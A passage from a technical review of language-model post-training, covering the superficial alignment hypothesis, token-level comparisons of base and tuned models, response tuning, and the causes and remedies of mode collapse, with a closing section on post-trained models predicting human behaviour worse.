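Training with random rewards also has different effects on different starting models. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they improve the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though not those of Olmo 3. Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model was already likely to produce. If a model's most common answers to mathematics questions are correct, rewarding answers at random will mostly reinforce correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues raise another possibility, that some developers' midtraining data contained the test questions. Outsiders cannot check this when the data are secret.

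Clay and colleagues also changed the starting point directly. Before rewarding models for producing a line of film dialogue, they trained some copies to be more likely to produce it and others to be less likely. The first group learned quickly, but copies whose probability of producing the line had fallen almost to zero never learned it from an all-or-nothing reward.

Besides tilting the corpus by selecting documents, developers could build human preferences into pretraining. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). In their most successful method, they labelled each piece of the corpus as good or bad according to a reward model's score. The language model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers prompted it with the "good" label when generating output. This cut undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and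 worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The label works much like a well-chosen prefix, except that the developers add it to the corpus themselves.

The term "base model" therefore has no single meaning. Some of a model's move towards being an assistant happens during midtraining, and it is counted as part of the base model if a comparison starts from a checkpoint taken after midtraining, but as post-training if the comparison starts from an earlier one.

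### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues argued in *LIMA* (2023) that the step from base model to assistant is shallow. They fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, which they selected from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow or wrote themselves, and obtained a capable assistant. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the base model is seen as a mixture of authors, alignment would change which author the model writes as without changing what any author knows.

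The success of a small dataset is only indirect evidence that post-training changes a model little, because a small dataset could still change a model a great deal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) therefore compared models token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave a prompt to a post-trained model, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, and recorded its response under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. At each position in that response, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, then checked where it ranked the post-trained model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

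Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share is slightly more than the 5–7% that the paper gives for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried knowledge were mostly unshifted. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choice was also "Chihuahua", and it gave the same weight and length for the dog.

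The models differed most at the start of a response. Soon after the fifth token, the post-trained model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and towards the end the base model's probability for it could approach 1. The opening words indicate a good deal about what kind of text will follow, so given "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could complete the answer fluently without further training.

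Lin and colleagues concluded that a prompt might achieve most of what alignment requires. Their method, URIAL, places general instructions and as few as three example exchanges before the user's question, without changing the model's parameters. Each example response affirms the question, gives a detailed list, and ends with a summary and any safety warnings. GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 instructions from nine datasets for qualities that included helpfulness, factuality and safety. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat.

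OpenAI's best prefix for GPT-3 had done much worse against InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues had stronger base models and wrote their examples in the style of a polished assistant. That style may also have influenced the judge, GPT-4, since its verdicts in other tests changed substantially with response length alone.

### Training on responses without instructions

An, Kim and Kim used response tuning, which is SFT with the instructions removed, in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). The model trains on responses alone, each following a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It never sees which instruction a response belongs to, though that pairing is most of what SFT is supposed to teach. It receives instructions only at test time. Hewitt and colleagues independently investigated the same idea in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*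 (2024).

The base models, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, rarely gave a valid response to an instruction. After response tuning, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters gave responses that human raters found acceptable 84% of the time, and one with 9 billion did so 90% of the time. When the training responses included refusals of unsafe requests, but not the requests, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses.

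A simple calculation suggests why this can work. In an idealised version of response tuning, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor f(y) that does not depend on the instruction:

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) f(y) / Z(x)

Suppose that, for the moon-landing prompt, a base model gives probability 0.80 to another request, 0.02 to an explanation of the moon landing and 0.00001 to a soup recipe. Suppose also that training on assistants' responses multiplies the weight of every complete answer, including the recipe, by 100 and divides the weight of requests by 10. Of these three, the explanation then gets 96% of the probability, another request 4% and the recipe 0.05%. The training has only taught the model to answer, and the answer fits the question because the base model already gave a soup recipe a very low probability after this prompt.

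Response tuning trains a model on responses without their instructions, so it cannot teach the model to follow the details of an instruction more closely. After response tuning, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the individual requirements in a set of complex instructions, compared with 77% after ordinary SFT on the same data. For example, when asked for thermodynamics exam questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, the response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions. In length-corrected comparisons judged by GPT-4, response-tuned Gemma 2 models beat the ordinary SFT versions about 38–40% of the time.

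An and colleagues also measured knowledge and reasoning on six benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9 before any tuning, 56.2 after ordinary SFT on the Alpaca dataset and 54.1 after response tuning on it. The tuned models were much more useful but scored slightly lower, as we would expect if training changed the form of their answers and added no knowledge.

### What a few tokens can change

Alignment can greatly change the probability of a whole response while shifting only a few of its tokens. The low share of shifted tokens, which Lin and colleagues took as evidence that alignment makes only a small difference, therefore does not support that conclusion for whole responses. Suppose a 400-token answer contains 20 shifted tokens, or 5%, and the base model gave each of them a probability of 5%. These tokens alone multiply the answer's probability under the base model by 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.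 If the post-trained model gives each of them 90%, they make the answer about 10²⁵ times as likely as before.

KL divergence also adds up across a response, so KL(π‖π0) for the whole response is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the responses that the trained model writes. A few large terms can dominate this sum, but a count of shifted positions ignores their size. The count also misses some changes entirely. If post-training raises the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 30% to 99%, the position still counts as unshifted.

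The figure of 10⁻²⁶ applies to one exact wording, and a base model might express the same answer in an enormous number of other ways. The figure shows that the distribution over complete texts has moved a long way, but not that the base model would hardly ever be helpful. URIAL's results suggest that a fairly short prefix can recover much of the helpfulness.

The share of shifted tokens also doesn't distinguish style from knowledge. *ADEPT* (2025) applies Lin and colleagues' count to continued pretraining, in which developers train a base model on more text to add to its knowledge. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ordinary continued pretraining shifted 5.6% of tokens in one comparison and 4.4% in another. Lin and colleagues found similar or higher shares for alignment and considered that change superficial.

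Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, repeated the count for two ways of training on reasoning problems, SFT and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | Source | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
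| Alignment of Llama-2-7B | Lin and colleagues | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Continued pretraining, first comparison | *ADEPT* | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| SFT on reasoning | Zhang and colleagues | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning | Zhang and colleagues | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The last two rows measure only part of the distance from web text. The starting models in *The Imitation Game* came from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, and at least one had already been post-trained. Still, the difference between the SFT and GRPO results is what one would expect if SFT trains a model toward someone else's text and GRPO trains it toward its own successful responses. The tokens that SFT shifted included many words from the phrasing of the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed", while those that GRPO shifted were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

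In one GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, the model's behaviour changed visibly while its token probabilities shifted very little. The average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.81 and the average response grew from about 850 tokens to 1,330, but the KL divergence from the reference model stayed below 0.004. If that figure is an average per token, as is usual, the divergence adds up to as much as 5 nats over a 1,330-token response, enough to change the probability of a typical response by a factor of more than 100.

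*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one version, SimpleRL, the next-token distribution was almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions. For DAPO, a version trained without a KL penalty, the share was more than 83%. An SFT version of the same base model differed from it at many more positions.

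The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold, they took the next token from SimpleRL. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the same as SimpleRL's own. In the reverse experiment, SimpleRL wrote the solutions, and about 29 tokens from the base model lowered its accuracy to 8%. Most of these replacement tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

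DAPO had improved more, and transferring the improvement took more tokens. Swapping about 280 tokens per solution, or 8% of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to 44%. In all these experiments accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. A few early swaps could make a measurable difference because they affected everything written afterwards.

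The word "superficial" conflates how much training changes the outcome with how far it moves the model from the tokens it already favored. In these results, replacing a few tokens changed the outcome greatly, but the new tokens were seldom unlikely under the base model. Where the distributions differed most, SimpleRL's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. This pattern does not hold for every training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that encourages more exploration. At the positions that changed most, GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates, while the variant kept only about half of the top 20. The variant was also more than ten times as likely as GRPO to have as its first choice a token with a probability below 0.1% under the base model. A later section discusses whether reinforcement learning can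 also add new abilities.

Lin and colleagues' observation that differences fade over the course of a response does not extend to models that reason at length. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and counted how often a much smaller Qwen2.5 base model would have ranked a different token first. The rate fell to about 20% early in a response, then rose and stayed at around 30%.

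The two models' difference in size probably explains some of this disagreement, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout. The disputed tokens were typically "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the beginnings of sentences. A reasoning model repeatedly reconsiders what to do next, so one good opening is not enough to make the base model continue in the same way. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

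### The shortest program that adapts a model

Raghavendra and colleagues criticized the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that if a model already had the knowledge and abilities for a task, a few examples should be enough to bring out its best performance. On many tasks, they found that scores kept improving with a great deal of further training. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that a thousand examples still produced most of the improvement, and nobody had defined how much was enough to support the hypothesis.

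Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that covers both sides. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. If the program may use the parameters θ of a model, the complexity becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which score(P, θ) ≥ δ

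where P is a program. The hypothesis then says that many tasks which are complex on their own become simple once a program can call on a pretrained model. The level δ has to be part of the definition, because 70% accuracy may need hardly any added information while 90% needs a great deal. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the hypothesis in this form.

The earlier calculation can also be expressed in bits, like program length. Encoding a text takes −log₂ p bits if a model gives the text probability p, so encoding the 20 shifted tokens, at 5% each, takes about 86 bits, or 11 bytes. This is a small amount of information, even though the ratio of probabilities is very large. But an adaptation program has to supply the right choices for every prompt, not just for one answer.

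Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones. Some contained a prompt with a few examples, as URIAL does. Others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them. A third kind contained a small set of extra parameters to add to the model. The researchers counted the examples or parameters toward each program's length, but not the standard software libraries.

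Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle of the range, and extra parameters among the longest. Small datasets, small parameter updates and clever prompts had been separate arguments for the hypothesis, but on this account all three are ways of looking for a short program.

The programs could be very short compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no pretrained model scored above 30% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of about 500 bytes raised a standard English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4.

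Chen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025 with a different test. They counted knowledge as superficial only if training a model's final output layer could bring it out, and found that training this layer alone was not enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same kind of training on Olmo 3 and found that the programs it produced were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason why knowledge must be accessible through that layer to count as already present.

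They also compared checkpoints from different points in training. The best program for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 1.1% on GSM8K when the model's parameters were randomly initialised, and 67.6% with the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining. But getting the best results from a pretrained model could take a long program. The pretrained Olmo 3 needed one of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, improved until the program was around 6.2 gigabytes long.

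After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made hardly any difference. This suggests that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach, which is a more precise version of OpenAI's old remark that post-training "unlocks" abilities.

Post-training may do more than "unlock" existing abilities, however. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4% after pretraining to 82.8% after post-training, a level that none of the programs had reached from the pretrained model. A better program might exist, since the search gives only an upper limit on complexity. The post-training data for both models also included training examples for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which could explain part of both the gain and the fall in program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two further tasks to examine this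 effect.

Finding a short program can also take a lot of compute, which the definition doesn't count. The initial post-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. The developers then continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension alone used about 4,700 GPU-days, nearly 12% of the roughly 40,700 used for the first stage of pretraining. For InstructGPT, all of post-training used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

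## Why do post-trained models give less varied answers?

Many requests have a large number of equally good answers. There is no single best metaphor about time, for example, or name for the hero of a short story. If all the good answers have the same reward, the tilted distribution keeps them in the reference model's proportions, so in theory post-training should remove the bad answers without favouring any of the good ones. But post-trained models often repeat the same few answers, which researchers call mode collapse.

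One measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt, drawn independently, are identical:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

Its inverse, 1/C, is the number of equally likely responses that would collide just as often. In the earlier example with four responses to the moon-landing prompt, the reference model often writes another request, so its C is 0.44, equivalent to 2.3 equally likely responses. The target is equivalent to 3.1 responses at β = 1 and 1.9 at β = 0.5. Tilting a model towards good answers can therefore make its responses more or less varied, depending on its original distribution and the strength of the tilt.

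### The evidence

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) gave early evidence that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following, as summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). Skobelev and colleagues also cite Karouzos et al. (2026), in which some model families lost the most variety during SFT and others during DPO.

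The repetition is easy to count in fiction. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Names such as Elara and Elias recurred. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model had chosen from about 14 equally common names.

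*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that answers to open-ended prompts are strikingly alike, both within one model and across models. In its best-known example, responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled what each response compared time to, and neither the labels nor several statistical analyses showed two clusters. They also object that the original paper used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, because answers to the same question naturally have more in common than answers to different questions. Some similarity remained beyond this effect, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

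The evidence is clearer when the correct distribution is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When they specified option A with probability 70% and option B with 30%, it chose A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. Across seven such targets, the model gave a single answer in over 94% of calls.

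Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, flattens the probabilities, but not enough to fix this. A temperature of T divides the difference between two options' log probabilities by T. For some targets the difference was more than 14, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14/log(70/30), or about 17, while OpenAI allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five targets. They measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1.

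| Model | Error before post-training | Error after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were also unreliable samplers, and all of them failed on both uneven five-way targets. But post-training made sampling worse, and RLHF cannot be the only reason, because Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training with verifiable rewards. Further training alone does not seem to be responsible, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions, had an error of only 0.17.

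The same models could still describe the distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities of all the options in one response, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The gap plausibly arises because post-training usually scores each response on its own. A judge who sees only the answer "42" cannot tell whether the model would have given a different number on another call, so the reward does not favour a model that varies its answers. But a judge can check a list of probabilities, because the whole list is in a single response.

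### Raters like familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the preference data. As Skobelev and colleagues describe its findings, annotators show typicality bias: they tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that fitted the annotators' judgements perfectly would reproduce this bias.

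To see the effect, suppose that raters' judgements reflect a reward r(y) for quality plus a bonus of α log π0(y) for familiarity, where α is the strength of the bias. The tilted distribution is then

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp[(r(y) + α log π0(y))/β] = π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

With this bias, training raises the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good responses to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving it. If α/β = 2, the exponent is 3, and the 2 to 1 ratio between the clear explanation of the moon landing and the short story becomes 8 to 1. Even a weak bias can have this effect, since α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 give the same result.

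Typicality bias can only widen existing differences in probability between answers. If the reference model gave ten good answers equal probability, they would stay equally likely. The bias in preference data also cannot explain the variety that a model loses during SFT, before it has seen any comparisons.

### Small differences in reward

A small β magnifies tiny differences in reward, just as it turned a 60% majority into near-unanimity earlier. When answers are equally good, these differences may not reflect anyone's preference.

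Suppose a prompt has very many equally good answers, and the reward model's scores for them differ only by random error, normally distributed with standard deviation s. The target's collision probability is then exp((s/β)²) times the reference model's. With s = 0.1, collisions become 2.7 times as common at β = 0.1 and 55 times as common at β = 0.05. The increase is so large because halving β quadruples the exponent.

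### Common answers get larger updates

Answers with identical rewards can drift apart during training as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives how the odds between two outcomes change when a model maximises average reward by gradient ascent and can adjust each outcome separately:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p_i is the probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so common outcomes gain more.

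In the moon-landing example, the clear explanation and the story both start with an advantage of 2.3. The clear explanation's term is 0.10 × 2.3 = 0.23, and the story's is 0.05 × 2.3 = 0.115, so the clear explanation's lead grows even though the rewards are equal. When the two together reach 90% of the probability, their ratio has grown from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1.

The ideal update described earlier preserves the ratio between equally rewarded responses. Gradient ascent can give a different result because it follows the slope of expected reward with respect to the model's parameters, whereas the ideal update chooses the best new distribution within a limited distance of the old one. A real network's parameters affect many responses at once, so its behaviour may not match either calculation.

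### Targets that a model cannot represent

The previous explanations assume that a model could in principle match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers what happens when it can't. If a check gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, then as β falls, the tilted distribution approaches one that contains only the passing responses, with the same relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

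A language model writes one token at a time, however, which makes the filtered distribution hard to match. Its probability for each next token would have to be

π0(token | text so far) × P(pass | text so far, token) / P(pass | text so far)

For a mathematics problem, this means weighting every possible first step by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer perhaps hundreds of tokens later. Learning one correct solution and repeating it is much easier.

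Dymetman demonstrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, and nine of the 27 possible sequences do. The reference model's sequences pass about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot take the first into account. The easiest way for it to pass is to copy the previous token each time. The table gives the result of optimising reward with a KL penalty.

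| β | Most probable sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered distribution gives about 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences that the trained model drops. Another model with the same limitation, trained to minimise the forward KL from the filtered distribution, covered that distribution far better, but only 39% of its outputs passed. The limitation created a trade-off between variety and correctness, and a small β favoured correctness.

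Dymetman calls the extension to real language models a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Real models have vastly more capacity than his three-token model, although theorists have proved that for some simple checks no model that writes token by token can match the filtered distribution. More capacity would not necessarily prevent collapse. When he changed his model so that it could represent the target, gradient ascent still collapsed at very small β, because the strong early pressure to pass the check drove the model towards a few sequences.

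### Noise that accumulates

To isolate the effect of the sampling errors described earlier, Huang and colleagues had a model repeatedly generate responses and train on them, with a reward of 1 for every response so that there was nothing to learn. Such an update doesn't change the parameters on average, but the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, still fell over time.

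Chance imbalances in sampling can make a model's answers less varied, even when training favors none of them. Suppose a model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, and a chance imbalance in the sampled answers moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. The average of the two outcomes is still 50/50, but in both the entropy has dropped from 0.69 to 0.67 nats. Later updates start from the uneven split. Some will move it back, but once an answer has become very rare, the model hardly ever generates it, so training can rarely reinforce it.

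Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, though real networks may not always meet this condition. Their proof also applies when every response gets a reward of −1. This is surprising because such a reward penalises common responses most often, which should spread the probabilities out. In the experiment, entropy usually rose a little at each step, but occasional large falls outweighed the rises. Techniques that make the updates less noisy also slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

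### Narrow examples and chat templates

SFT on examples with little variety can make a model's answers less varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model that faithfully reproduces such a dataset will be repetitive even if its training worked as intended.

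The template around a conversation is another possible cause. *The Price of Format* (2025) links templates to a systematic collapse in diversity. This fits the view of a base model as a mixture of authors, with the template indicating who is writing. However, Jang and colleagues found that changing the parameters is enough to reduce variety. They kept the prompt fixed and added increasing multiples of the difference between the fine-tuned and base parameters to a base model. OLMo 2's sampling error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 for the fine-tuned model, and to 0.41 when they added 1.25 times the difference.

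### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Some researchers treat the KL penalty as a safeguard against this loss of variety. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to produce reasoning mistakes and another to detect them. They argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse by keeping every possible action's probability above zero.

The tilted distribution never removes a response completely, because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. But at β = 0.05, lowering a response's reward by 0.5 divides its odds by about 22,000. Someone who asks the question a hundred times will almost certainly never see that response.

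The penalty for total collapse is also limited. For a model that always gave the clear explanation, the KL divergence was only 2.30, so with a small enough β, almost any gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Dymetman's model collapsed with the penalty in place. Skobelev and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that common combinations of reward and penalty have concentrated optima whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses. A large β preserves variety, but it preserves bad answers as well as good ones.

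### When fewer answers are better

Less variety can be a good thing. If a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all of an aligned model's answers had the same meaning. This agreement is desirable if the shared answer is true.

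Entropy alone cannot distinguish this kind of narrowing from mode collapse. If a model answers correctly with probability ρ, Huang and colleagues divide its entropy into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct answers) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong answers)

Here h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers were usually several times as varied as correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 10 for correct answers and 40 for wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy from 15% to 90% then lowers its total entropy from 35.9 to 13.3, although the correct answers are as varied as before. To detect mode collapse, researchers therefore need to measure variety only among acceptable answers. This is easy in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but for a poem someone first has to decide which poems are acceptable.

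### What remedies have achieved

The simplest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. They think *Artificial Hivemind* lacked support for its conclusion that changes at inference time, such as different prompts, were not enough and that developers would have to change training.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes using a model's ability to describe a distribution. A user might ask for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draw one according to those probabilities. Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking plainly for all the answers gave 92.4% coverage on a set of simple questions with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, when each model could give up to 100 answers. The original verbalized sampling prompt gave 89.3%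 and 77.6%. A model that writes a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it cannot do across separate calls.

Banning overused answers works less well. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of forbidden names, the models overused other names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. In a much more effective method, the model wrote a story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities, from which a program drew one set. This reduced collisions by 89%. Keeping count of used names and making them less likely increased the reduction to 95%.

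Changes to training can act on the causes more directly. Huang and colleagues replaced the usual KL penalty with one that applies only to correct responses. It measures how much more likely each correct response has become than under the reference model, and penalises deviations from the average across correct responses. The model can therefore make correct answers more common overall without being penalised, as long as their proportions relative to each other stay the same. On mathematics problems, this preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty and reached higher accuracy.

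The correction in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, also worked in a controlled test. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region even with an exploration bonus. The corrected version reached all four, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

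Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained a model to sample from distributions stated in its prompt. GRPO cannot do this if every response in a group gets the same score for how well the group matches the target, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and nothing is left. Their solution gives each response its own score:

score = 2 × (target probability of this outcome − its share among the other responses)

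If 48 of 64 coin tosses come up heads and the target is 50%, each head scores −0.49 and each tail scores +0.52, so training makes tails more likely.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at first gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. After training, it gave 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high. On types of distribution not seen in training, its median error, after allowing for chance, was 0.38. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one had before training, and the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. Arabi and colleagues report that the model's general abilities remained largely intact, which was not the case when they used supervised training on the target probabilities. Their method needs a known target over a limited set of outcomes, which a request for a metaphor does not provide.

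Human answers can serve as a target for how varied a model's answers should be. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small post-trained models on human survey responses and on people's solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves on the surveys 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. On the programming problems, the models' solutions ranged from less alike than the human ones to considerably more alike, so post-trained models can also be too varied. With enough data, fine-tuning moved the models towards the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

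They also prove that the difference between the model's collision probability and people's is at most √KL(people‖model). A model that fits people's answers closely enough must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. But a collision probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1, which can easily happen over a long response. A model could also have exactly the right amount of variety and still favour answers that few people would give.

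## What do post-trained models lose as predictors of people?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, and people write a lot about what they choose and why. A base model should therefore predict human behaviour fairly well. If post-training shifts the model from predicting internet text to producing helpful responses, its predictions of human behaviour should get worse.

The tilted distribution shows when this would happen. Let p(y) be the probability that a person gives response y, and score a model by its average loss, −log π(y), on people's responses. The logarithm of π*(y) is log π0(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, so moving from the reference model to the target changes the loss by

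log Z − E_p[r(y)]/β

where E_p[r(y)] is the average reward of the responses that people give. If the reference model already matches people perfectly, this change is never negative, and it is zero only when all their responses have the same reward. But an imperfect model can become a better predictor if people mostly do what the reward favours.

### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't. The model reads the instructions, the stimuli and the participant's earlier responses, and is scored by its loss on the participant's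 next response.

Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The size of the loss was measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average Cohen's d across experiments was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training on reasoning and 0.07 for training on images.

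These effects are small, since by convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the post-trained model was worse than a random score from the base model 54% of the time. But some human choices are hard for any model to predict, which increases the standard deviation and makes d smaller. So d can be small even when the difference is very consistent, as it is here.

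Post-trained models may predict people worse partly because they are too sure of the most common choice. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that predicts exactly this has an average log loss of 0.61, while one that gives A 95% has a loss of 0.93. Both models rate A most likely, so both are right 70% of the time. If post-training only made predictions more extreme, accuracy would stay the same or rise. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in the experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must change which choice the models rate most likely.

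The gap has grown in newer instruction-tuned Qwen models, with d rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did. The trend also comes from a single developer's models.

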